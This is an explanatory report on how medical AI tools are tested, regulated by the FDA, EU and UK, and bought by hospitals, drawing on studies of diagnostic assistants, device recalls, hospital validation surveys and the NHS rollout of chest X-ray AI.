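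The largest test in ordinary care took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes, and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant.

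This is much stronger evidence than a score on written cases, because the clinicians were treating their own patients. However, the reviewers worked from the notes, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce apparent errors without improving care. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the assistant and 4.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda and the health organisation PATH planned a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes.

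Google's experimental assistant AMIE questions patients itself. In a 2025 study, Tao Tu and colleagues had actors describe 159 cases by text chat to AMIE and to 20 primary care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. However, most doctors are not used to consulting by text.

Researchers tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and reported the results in 2026. A hundred people chatted with AMIE before a primary care appointment while a supervisor watched, ready to stop the conversation. Supervisors stopped none of the conversations, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Blinded graders rated its diagnoses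 about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The patients had all booked appointments, so the study provides little evidence about how AMIE would handle an emergency.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper on how the agency might evaluate medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content). The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and takes no position on whether existing law would allow the ideas in it. MedTech Dive reported that, according to the FDA's parent department, the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, counts one, an UpDoc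 product cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement.

The first proposal is a grid for grading risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if a user relied on a wrong output. Among the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

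The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" might not make an instruction any less directive. A conversation can also drift from general information into instructions. Sending too many people to hospital would count as an error, as would sending too few.

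The second proposal is based on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, with the underlying model configured as it will be for patients. These would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user tries to go beyond it, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. The options, in increasing order of rigour, are past cases, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

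According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing the performance of many devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because half of all clinicians are better than the median, and many patients and doctors in Arvidsson's Swedish survey wanted AI to do better than humans.

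In its third proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards, for instance by repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations and watching for declining performance.

### Arguments for and against the proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports grading risk on two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. Without these, it argues, two companies could describe similar products differently, and companies might design products to fall just inside a category with lighter requirements. It also objects to the word "competency", which could imply a general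 ability like a doctor's, and prefers tests of specific tasks within the intended use. Such tests would make the benchmarks easier to interpret, because a high average over many tasks can hide a failure at one, as ChatGPT Health's asthma results showed.

The Chamber's other objection, that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because patients use it, is less convincing. Bean's participants often failed to identify the right condition even when the model had named it, which supports requiring manufacturers to prove that patients can use a tool safely.

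Critics from law firms say the proposals leave out the hardest decisions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should set the standard for a product whose answers vary. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the grid does not specify how much evidence each part would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away. Responsibility is also disputed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

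Innolitics supports requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale captures one version of a product in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues as the model changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. In MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the attention to monitoring, but said that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Lenz doubts the FDA will follow through, because it has offered a similar trade for other devices and, in her experience, has been reluctant to accept it.

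Whether the trade is safe depends on how common the errors are. Suppose the practice's assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and clinicians review 200 random conversations a month. They would have an 18% chance of seeing any dangerous advice in a given month, and would need to review about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If an update doubled the error rate, they would need to review about 23,500 conversations before the update and as many after it to detect the change reliably. Reviewers could improve their chances by concentrating on conversations that mention chest pain, breathlessness or suicidal thoughts, but they would still need to find out what happened to the patients the assistant sent home.

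Monitoring a tool after sale can reasonably replace some of the evidence from before sale if its errors are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to correct afterwards, as with advice about poison ivy. The manufacturer of an assistant that decides whether chest pain can wait should have to test it on a large set of real emergencies before selling it.

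## What regulators ask for, and why it is often little

A hospital that wants to buy the chest X-ray tool will usually find that a regulator has already allowed its sale. Regulators often allow a sale without seeing a test at new hospitals, a study with clinicians or any evidence about patients' health, so permission to sell the tool is not proof that it works, though some buyers treat it as proof.

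### Three routes to the American market

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations between September 1995 and June 2026, including 335 in 2025 alone. Manufacturers reach the market by three main routes:

| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer has to show | AI authorisations |
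|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk | The device is safe and effective, since there is no older one to compare it with | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, normally with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

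For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, to show that the two are substantially equivalent. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes this as the new device being at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use, but the new one can use different technology if this raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness and the manufacturer's data show that it performs as well as the predicate. The manufacturer does not have to run a prospective study or show that either device helps patients.

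The evidence regulators require also depends on what the software is meant to do. If the X-ray tool marks possible tumours for a radiologist, the FDA's rules generally require a reader study showing that radiologists do better with it. If it only moves suspicious X-rays up the queue, tests of the software alone are usually enough. The manufacturer could therefore avoid a reader study by describing its flag as triage, even though radiologists may treat a flagged X-ray in much the same way under either description.

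The mammography software that the FDA approved in 1998 went through premarket approval. In 2020 the agency moved such programs, along with programs that mark lung nodules on chest X-rays, to the easier 510(k) route because it judged that specific testing rules could control their risks. Lehman and colleagues had reported in 2015 that the mammography software did not make American radiologists more accurate.

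### How weak evidence passes from one device to the next

Once the FDA has cleared a device, another company can use it as a predicate, so small differences can add up over several generations. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. A kit for detecting illicit drugs, cleared in 1995, led to a 2005 program that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. That program served as the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour of unknown origin began. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but how well the kit detects drugs is no guide to how well the 2008 test classifies tumours.

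A new device may also repeat the flaws of an ineffective predicate, according to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, which cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that its maker had recalled. Alshahrani notes that many AI devices trace back to predicates with no AI function.

Suppose the predicate for the X-ray tool finds 90% of lung cancers in ordinary primary care patients. The new tool also scores 90%, but on a test set full of large tumours, and it would find only 80% in a typical clinic. The two scores match, yet among 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have lung cancer, the older tool would find 180 cancers and the new one 160. A third company can then name the new tool as its predicate, and only has to match a product that finds 160. An FDA reviewer may notice the difference between the test sets and ask for more data, but the comparison with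 the predicate does not automatically reveal it.

A De Novo grant can start many such chains, because it creates a category that later products can enter through 510(k) clearance. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 grants had led to 181 later clearances, about eight each. A grant can also preserve good requirements, because the FDA attaches testing rules, called special controls, to each category. If those rules call for a reader study, every later product in the category needs one too.

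### Counting the evidence behind authorised devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the FDA's public 510(k) summaries for trial registration numbers, looked up the trials, and searched separately for published studies of patient outcomes. Only 34 devices had a registered trial, including 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices, which make up most of the list.

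Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give a much more favourable figure. Of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 505 had a clinical performance study in the FDA's public documents. The two papers were counting different things:

| Devices counted | Share | What a device needed to be counted | What the count misses |
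|---|---|---|---|
| 505 of 903 (Ren and colleagues) | 56% | A reported clinical performance study of any design, including one on old images | Whether the study was any good |
| 34 of 1,357 (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | 2.5% | A link to a registered trial | Unregistered studies, and trials the FDA's summary doesn't mention |
| 3 of 1,357 (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | 0.2% | A trial whose main outcome was patients' health, such as survival or quality of life | Trials that measured patients' health only as a secondary outcome |

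If the manufacturer of the X-ray tool tested it on 1,000 images from a hospital archive and described the study in its FDA submission, the tool would count among the 505 but not among the 34, because researchers rarely register studies of old images.

The two counts are closer when both include only prospective studies. Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025), who compiled the data on the 903 devices, found that only 41 of the 505 devices had a prospective study and 12 had a randomised one. Of the 34 registered trials, 30 were prospective. Nine of the 34 enrolled more than 500 people, and nine reported results by subgroup, such as age or sex.

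The figure of three is probably too low. The MASAI trial, for example, tested mammography software that the FDA had first cleared years earlier, so the original summary could not mention the trial. Manufacturers may also have run studies they never published. The list counts authorisations, including repeated ones for new versions of a product, and Alshahrani reduced its 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct devices. Even if the search found only one in ten of the devices with patient-outcome trials, the true number would be 30, or about 2%.

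### Whether untested devices cause more recalls

Recalls offer one way to check whether missing evidence matters. In the United States a recall can mean a correction, such as a software fix, as well as removal from the market. Ren and colleagues found these rates among the 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
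| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But the list includes scanners and other equipment with AI built in, and a manufacturer may recall a scanner for a fault unrelated to the AI. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. If combined products are also more likely to lack a clinical study, part of the threefold difference comes from the hardware.

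Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and for many other characteristics. For a typical radiology product that combined software and hardware and had no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study (95% credible interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% if it did not (1.6% to 16.8%). Credible intervals are the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with a study, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one. The researchers call missing information an important factor partly because they counted an 80% probability of increased risk as sufficient evidence, a lower threshold than most medical studies use.

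An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer association between a lack of reported validation and recalls. Of 950 devices, 60 were recalled, in 182 separate events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which may explain why their association is stronger than Ren's.

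Neither study shows that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test their products carefully may also write better software. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's data but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly, but large companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them.

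A recall also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Suppose the X-ray tool finds 80% of lung cancers when its maker promised 90%. The 20 extra missed cancers per 10,000 patients would be scattered across dozens of practices, and each would look like an ordinary missed cancer. Nobody would report a fault, so the tool would not be recalled. The absence of recalls is therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate.

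### Software that needs no clearance

The FDA never reviews some decision-support software. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
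- It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the 2022 version expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) gives the example of a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency also dropped wording that had ruled out exempting software that produces a risk score.

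The X-ray tool still needs clearance because it analyses an image. But its manufacturer could also sell a program that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a patient's age, smoking history, symptoms and blood count, and recommends a CT scan. If the program met the conditions, the FDA might never see any evidence for it, even though both products would send patients for the same scan. A hospital buying such a program could not assume that a regulator had checked even its basic accuracy figures.

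Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changes. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls it a significant shift that fits the government's aim of encouraging innovation. It quotes FDA commissioner Marty Makary as saying that regulation should move "at Silicon Valley speed." Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, so a manufacturer may make that judgement itself.

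The law firms Sheppard Mullin and Cooley read the FDA's treatment of automation bias differently. Sheppard Mullin reports that the FDA no longer discusses it under the third condition for exempting software from device regulation, which widens the exemption. Cooley adds that the FDA moved it to the fourth condition, so software that clinicians cannot properly check may still count as a device. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. Better evidence exists, including the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

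In the same week, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, which had adopted principles from IMDRF, the international regulators' forum. Akin reports that the FDA gave no reason and that the guidance had not changed what manufacturers had to submit. The withdrawal therefore left legal requirements unchanged, but it removed a public description of good evidence for medical software that buyers could have used when questioning manufacturers.

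### Harrison.ai's request to skip clearance

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells software for reading chest X-rays and other scans, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to go further and let companies with clearance for one imaging product sell others without a new 510(k) submission. The petition covered triage software and software that detects possible disease on images, helps diagnose it, or does both. A company could skip clearance for triage software only if it already had clearance for another triage product. In return for the exemption, companies would have to monitor performance after sale and sell only to sites that trained their users.

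Harrison.ai set out its reasons in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033, and warns that X-rays taken at night or in rural areas may wait a long time for a reading. Its chest X-ray software can look for more than 100 findings, but its nine American clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. The company blames this gap on regulation. It wants the FDA to make more use of data from other countries and to accept tests of the software alone instead of reader studies, which it describes as costly and often unlike real practice. Harrison.ai would profit from these changes, but the shortage is still real.

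Radiologists' organisations were wary of the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed it because radiology software can fail silently, and because a company's good mammography program does not show that its lung program will work. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) was more open and listed conditions the FDA should attach if it granted the petition. The college warned that exempt products would have no public 510(k) summary, currently the main source of information for anyone who has not bought the product. Hospitals would also have to do more checking, for which they receive no dedicated payment, and small practices might be unable to do it.

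On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Becker's Hospital Review). It also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The agency rejected the claim that radiologists would notice a product's errors, because a radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell whether the software's mark is right until the patient has had a biopsy (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

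The FDA examined every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software, and found that it had put all of them on hold during review. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. The agency took this as evidence that companies still need outside review. Harrison.ai replied that if every applicant fails at first, the FDA should re-examine its requirements.

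The statistic alone does not show who is right. The reviews protected patients if the holds led companies to correct biased test sets or withdraw exaggerated claims, but they mostly caused delay if companies only had to rewrite explanations. The FDA could settle much of the argument by publishing what changed between each submission and its clearance. Harrison.ai has similarly suggested that the agency record when its comments lead companies to remove findings from a product.

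The proposal to drop reader studies is harder to support. The American College of Radiology was willing to consider dropping them for products that only qualified readers of medical images would use, because such readers already have the necessary expertise. But a test of the software alone would have missed the main finding of Agarwal and colleagues, that an accurate program did not help radiologists on average.

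The FDA suggested that companies use pre-agreed update plans, which let them make specified changes without a new submission. These plans do not solve Harrison.ai's main problem, because a company still needs evidence that its software can detect each additional disease.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a manufacturer puts a CE mark on a device to show that it meets EU rules. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, an independent organisation chosen by a national authority, reviews the evidence first. Under the old rules, manufacturers could place most diagnostic software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so it needs outside review. Software goes into class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause serious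 harm, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The X-ray tool could be in class IIb or III, depending on how the manufacturer and the notified body judge the harm from a missed cancer.

In the European Union, a manufacturer must gather clinical evidence, but this can come from earlier publications or an equivalent device as well as from its own studies, and it usually doesn't have to run a randomised trial. Some older products can also stay on the market until the end of 2028 under transitional rules, as long as they don't change significantly. The evidence can be harder for buyers to get than in the United States, because only manufacturers of implants and class III devices have to publish a summary of it. For other devices, a hospital should ask for the manufacturer's clinical evaluation report.

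Buyers can look for published studies themselves, but many products have none. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) searched for papers on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for 173 products on sale in 2023. The share with at least one paper had risen from 36% to 66%. The share with a study of something beyond accuracy, such as clinicians' decisions, patients' health or costs, had risen from 18% to 31%. Despite this improvement, most papers still measured accuracy, only 16% were prospective, and fewer than half were independent of the manufacturer. The 31% can't be compared with the American 0.2%, because a paper about radiologists' decisions would count towards the first figure but not the second.

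The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for AI devices that need a notified body's review. Manufacturers will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep records of how the software runs, let humans oversee it, and state its accuracy. These requirements were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Even once they apply, the Act will not require a trial showing that patients benefit.

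Great Britain still bases its own rules on the older EU directives, which let much diagnostic software avoid outside review, and it also accepts devices with a CE mark. Since June 2025 it has required manufacturers to monitor their products more actively after sale. In 2023 NICE, which advises the health service, said it needed more research before it could recommend AI software for chest X-rays, but British hospitals could already legally buy the software.

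Regulators' decisions in rich countries also affect care in poorer ones. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that many low- and middle-income countries lack the capacity to assess AI themselves and rely on approvals from elsewhere. A clinic in such a country may therefore use a tool that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

### The case for asking little

Regulators have good reasons for not demanding a trial of every product. A trial of the X-ray tool would need about 26 million patients to show an effect on deaths. No company could pay for such a trial, and a small one might struggle to pay for a reader study. Strict requirements could leave hospitals with a few products, made by the largest manufacturers for common diseases, because a tool for a rare disease would never earn back the cost of testing it.

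A regulator's delay also does more harm than one hospital's, since it affects everybody at once. In a country where general practitioners order 2 million chest X-rays a year, a year's delay would lead to about 240 avoidable deaths, based on the earlier estimate for the X-ray tool. If the tool averts no deaths, a year of use would lead to about 60,000 needless CT scans.

Many products also carry little risk. Alshahrani found that 399 of the 1,614 American authorisations were for imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, with AI built in. If the AI only removes noise from an image, good tests of image quality may be enough, and a trial of patients' survival would waste money. If a radiologist reads every image, they may still catch a finding the AI misses, although automation bias makes that protection weaker than it looks.

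These arguments are weakest for software that rules out disease without a human reader or advises patients directly on whether to seek emergency care. Hospital-built tools raise a different difficulty, because the team that makes the tool also treats the patients and may never intend to sell it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that regulators should neither treat these tools as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

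Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring evidence in three stages for all AI devices. Manufacturers would test a product on old data from representative patients before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards run a trial of at least 2,000 people that measured patients' health. Requiring evidence in stages makes sense, but the fixed numbers do not suit every product. If 2% of participants had lung cancer, a study of 500 would include about ten cases and a trial of 2,000 about 40. Even detecting a fall in the number of late-stage diagnoses would take about 504,000 people in each arm, so the X-ray tool might pass or fail a trial of 2,000 largely by chance.

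A more practical first step would be to require manufacturers to publish the evidence they already have. A company that has tested its tool already has most of the details on the STARD-AI checklist, and reporting them would cost far less than running a new study. For 180 of the 903 devices in Ren's study, buyers cannot tell from the FDA's public documents whether a clinical study took place.

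## Why hospitals buy tools with little validation

A hospital can ask for better evidence than the regulator did, and it can test the chest X-ray tool on its own patients before paying for it. Most American hospitals do some testing of this kind, but they often leave part of their software untested, and hospitals with fewer resources tend to leave more of it untested.

### What hospitals check

The best-known figures come from a January 2025 paper by Paige Nong and colleagues, which used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. The sample was 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data. Only 44% had tested them for bias, such as more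 false alarms in one ethnic group than in another.

Those figures probably count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey and its 2024 successor in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2023, 63% of the hospitals using predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had tested some or a few. In 2024, 71% had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy.

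The 2024 averages hide large differences. The last three columns cover only hospitals that used predictive models:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitors all or most in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
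| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and hospitals in groups grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, although the figure for independent hospitals comes from fewer than 200 of them. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test their models, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to.

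The survey may overstate how many hospitals in larger groups tested tools on their own patients' data. The question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes even if only a city hospital in its group had run one. The first Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied widely within one network, so a test at one member hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

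The newest national survey covers AI use but not testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of 2,203 hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. After adjustment for other differences, the most profitable fifth of hospitals were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive AI.

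A smaller survey from August 2026 is more encouraging, but it sampled only 25 executives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group that ran it with KLAS Research, reports that 92% of organisations, or 23 of the 25, evaluate outside companies' AI tools before using them. "Evaluate" could mean anything from formal test cases to a limited pilot, and only 44% had a dedicated place to test AI.

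### Why the testing doesn't happen

*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) lists the reasons Nong's team suggested: cost, underestimating the harm, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, and a belief that testing isn't required. Regulatory clearance encourages that belief. A committee can easily assume that an FDA-cleared product has been shown to help patients, when the company may only have shown that it resembles an older product.

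Hospitals also acquire many tools without a purchase decision. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their electronic records company, according to Chang and colleagues. A manager can switch on such a model without inviting bids or comparing it with a rival. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that took theirs from the records company (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). *A problem of Epic proportion*, a 2026 critique of the largest American records company, argues that the cost of changing systems keeps smaller competitors out.

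Bundling cannot be the whole explanation, because hospitals using the leading medical records company were more likely than other hospitals to have tested their models for accuracy (80% versus 52%). This may be because they are larger and richer. The company's dominance may still limit their choice of models.

American hospitals have little financial reason to check how well a tool works, because insurers mostly pay for each service regardless of what happens to the patient. For years Medicare paid extra for mammograms read with the older detection software, although the software didn't make radiologists more accurate. If the chest X-ray tool causes 300 needless CT scans, a hospital paid per scan earns more because of the tool's poor specificity, though hospitals don't necessarily choose tools for that reason. An English hospital with a fixed budget has to pay for those scans itself, so it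 has more to gain from testing specificity.

Even a willing hospital may lack the data and staff to validate a tool. The manufacturer holds the test images and the breakdown of results by tumour size, while the buyer sees a summary. In a market survey described by Advisory Board (2025), 41% of respondents said limited vendor documentation was a barrier to auditing their AI. Large medical centres were more likely than small hospitals to be confident that they could produce a full audit record for regulators or insurers within 30 days (34% against 15%). Market surveys are rough guides, but this difference is consistent with the larger government survey.

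Contracts can also stop one hospital from warning another, because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results without the seller's consent. Hospital contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common such terms are in medical AI. In 2016 the US Congress barred makers of certified records systems from restricting what customers say about matters such as usability and safety, but the ban does not protect a hospital that buys X-ray software from a company that makes no such system.

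Finally, hospitals often buy a tool to save time or money, and judge it by whether it does. They can see faster reports or shorter queues within weeks, but a single hospital could not detect a change in lung cancer deaths.

### How the English health service bought chest AI

In summer 2023, NHS England set aside £21 million for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, to shorten waits and relieve overstretched staff. The money went to 66 of England's 124 acute trusts (which run general hospitals), grouped into regional imaging networks. That same year, NICE asked for more research on the X-ray software.

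Suppliers first had to qualify for a national list by submitting evidence on cybersecurity, compliance with medical device rules, the ability to install the product at many sites, and price, according to *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The entry requirements it describes do not include accuracy at English hospitals. Each network then set up a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and managers to score the bids. Quality, which could include clinical effectiveness, counted for 40–80% of the marks, and price for 20–50%.

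The winner could depend on how a network weighted quality and price. Suppose one product scores 90 for quality and 40 for price, and another scores 70 and 80. A network that gives quality 80% of the marks and price 20% would choose the first, by 80 to 72. A network that weights them equally would choose the second, by 75 to 65. In practice, most networks chose the supplier with the highest quality score.

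The panels' ability to judge quality is less certain. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each panel received four to nine bids. Some members said they lacked the knowledge to tell the bids apart. Others had too much technical paperwork, and suppliers had rarely adapted their bids to local computer systems. Some panels decided from documents alone, while others also saw presentations. Only two of the 16 suppliers that bid won contracts in the ten networks studied.

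NHS England expected hospitals to be using the tools by December 2023. The first of the 66 trusts started in spring 2024. By that November 24 had started, and by June 2025, 43 had. Trusts had to connect the software to different image systems and get approval from separate safety committees, often with forms that other trusts would not accept. Suppliers that lost bids demanded explanations, and some brought legal challenges. Trusts tried the software on old images, and some ran it silently for a while, but mainly to see whether it worked with their computers.

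The trusts' evaluation of the tools was weaker than their purchasing. They had to supply figures on their existing service before they received the money, yet seven of the ten networks struggled to produce them. Many trusts could not link X-ray records to cancer registrations, which they needed to do to measure the stage at which patients' cancers were found. Several were also changing their reporting codes or reorganising staff, and some of those changes had cut backlogs before the AI arrived. In a simple before-and-after comparison, those gains would appear to come from the software.

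The second phase reported in March 2026. The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) describes inconsistent results, with more patients followed up at some trusts and fewer at others. About 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious had gone to the front of the queue. Overall costs were lower than in the period just before the software was introduced, but the gain in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, was negligible. One supplier went bankrupt, so the trust using its tool had to stop. Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the tools, and their ability to do so apparently did not affect which trusts received funding.

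The randomised LungIMPACT trial came out about a week later. UCLH (2026), the London trust that led it, reports that moving flagged X-rays up the queue cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI ordering the queue and 46 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patients were mostly waiting for CT scans and clinic appointments. Of more than 93,000 X-rays, only 477 led to a CT scan within the national standard of 72 hours.

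In June 2026 the UK government nevertheless announced £20 million to extend the software to every trust in England by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the software "proven technology" and says radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously". As worded, this compares the average for all scans with an earlier figure for only the most complex ones. Even a fair comparison would measure only reporting time, which LungIMPACT had shown could fall without speeding up diagnosis.

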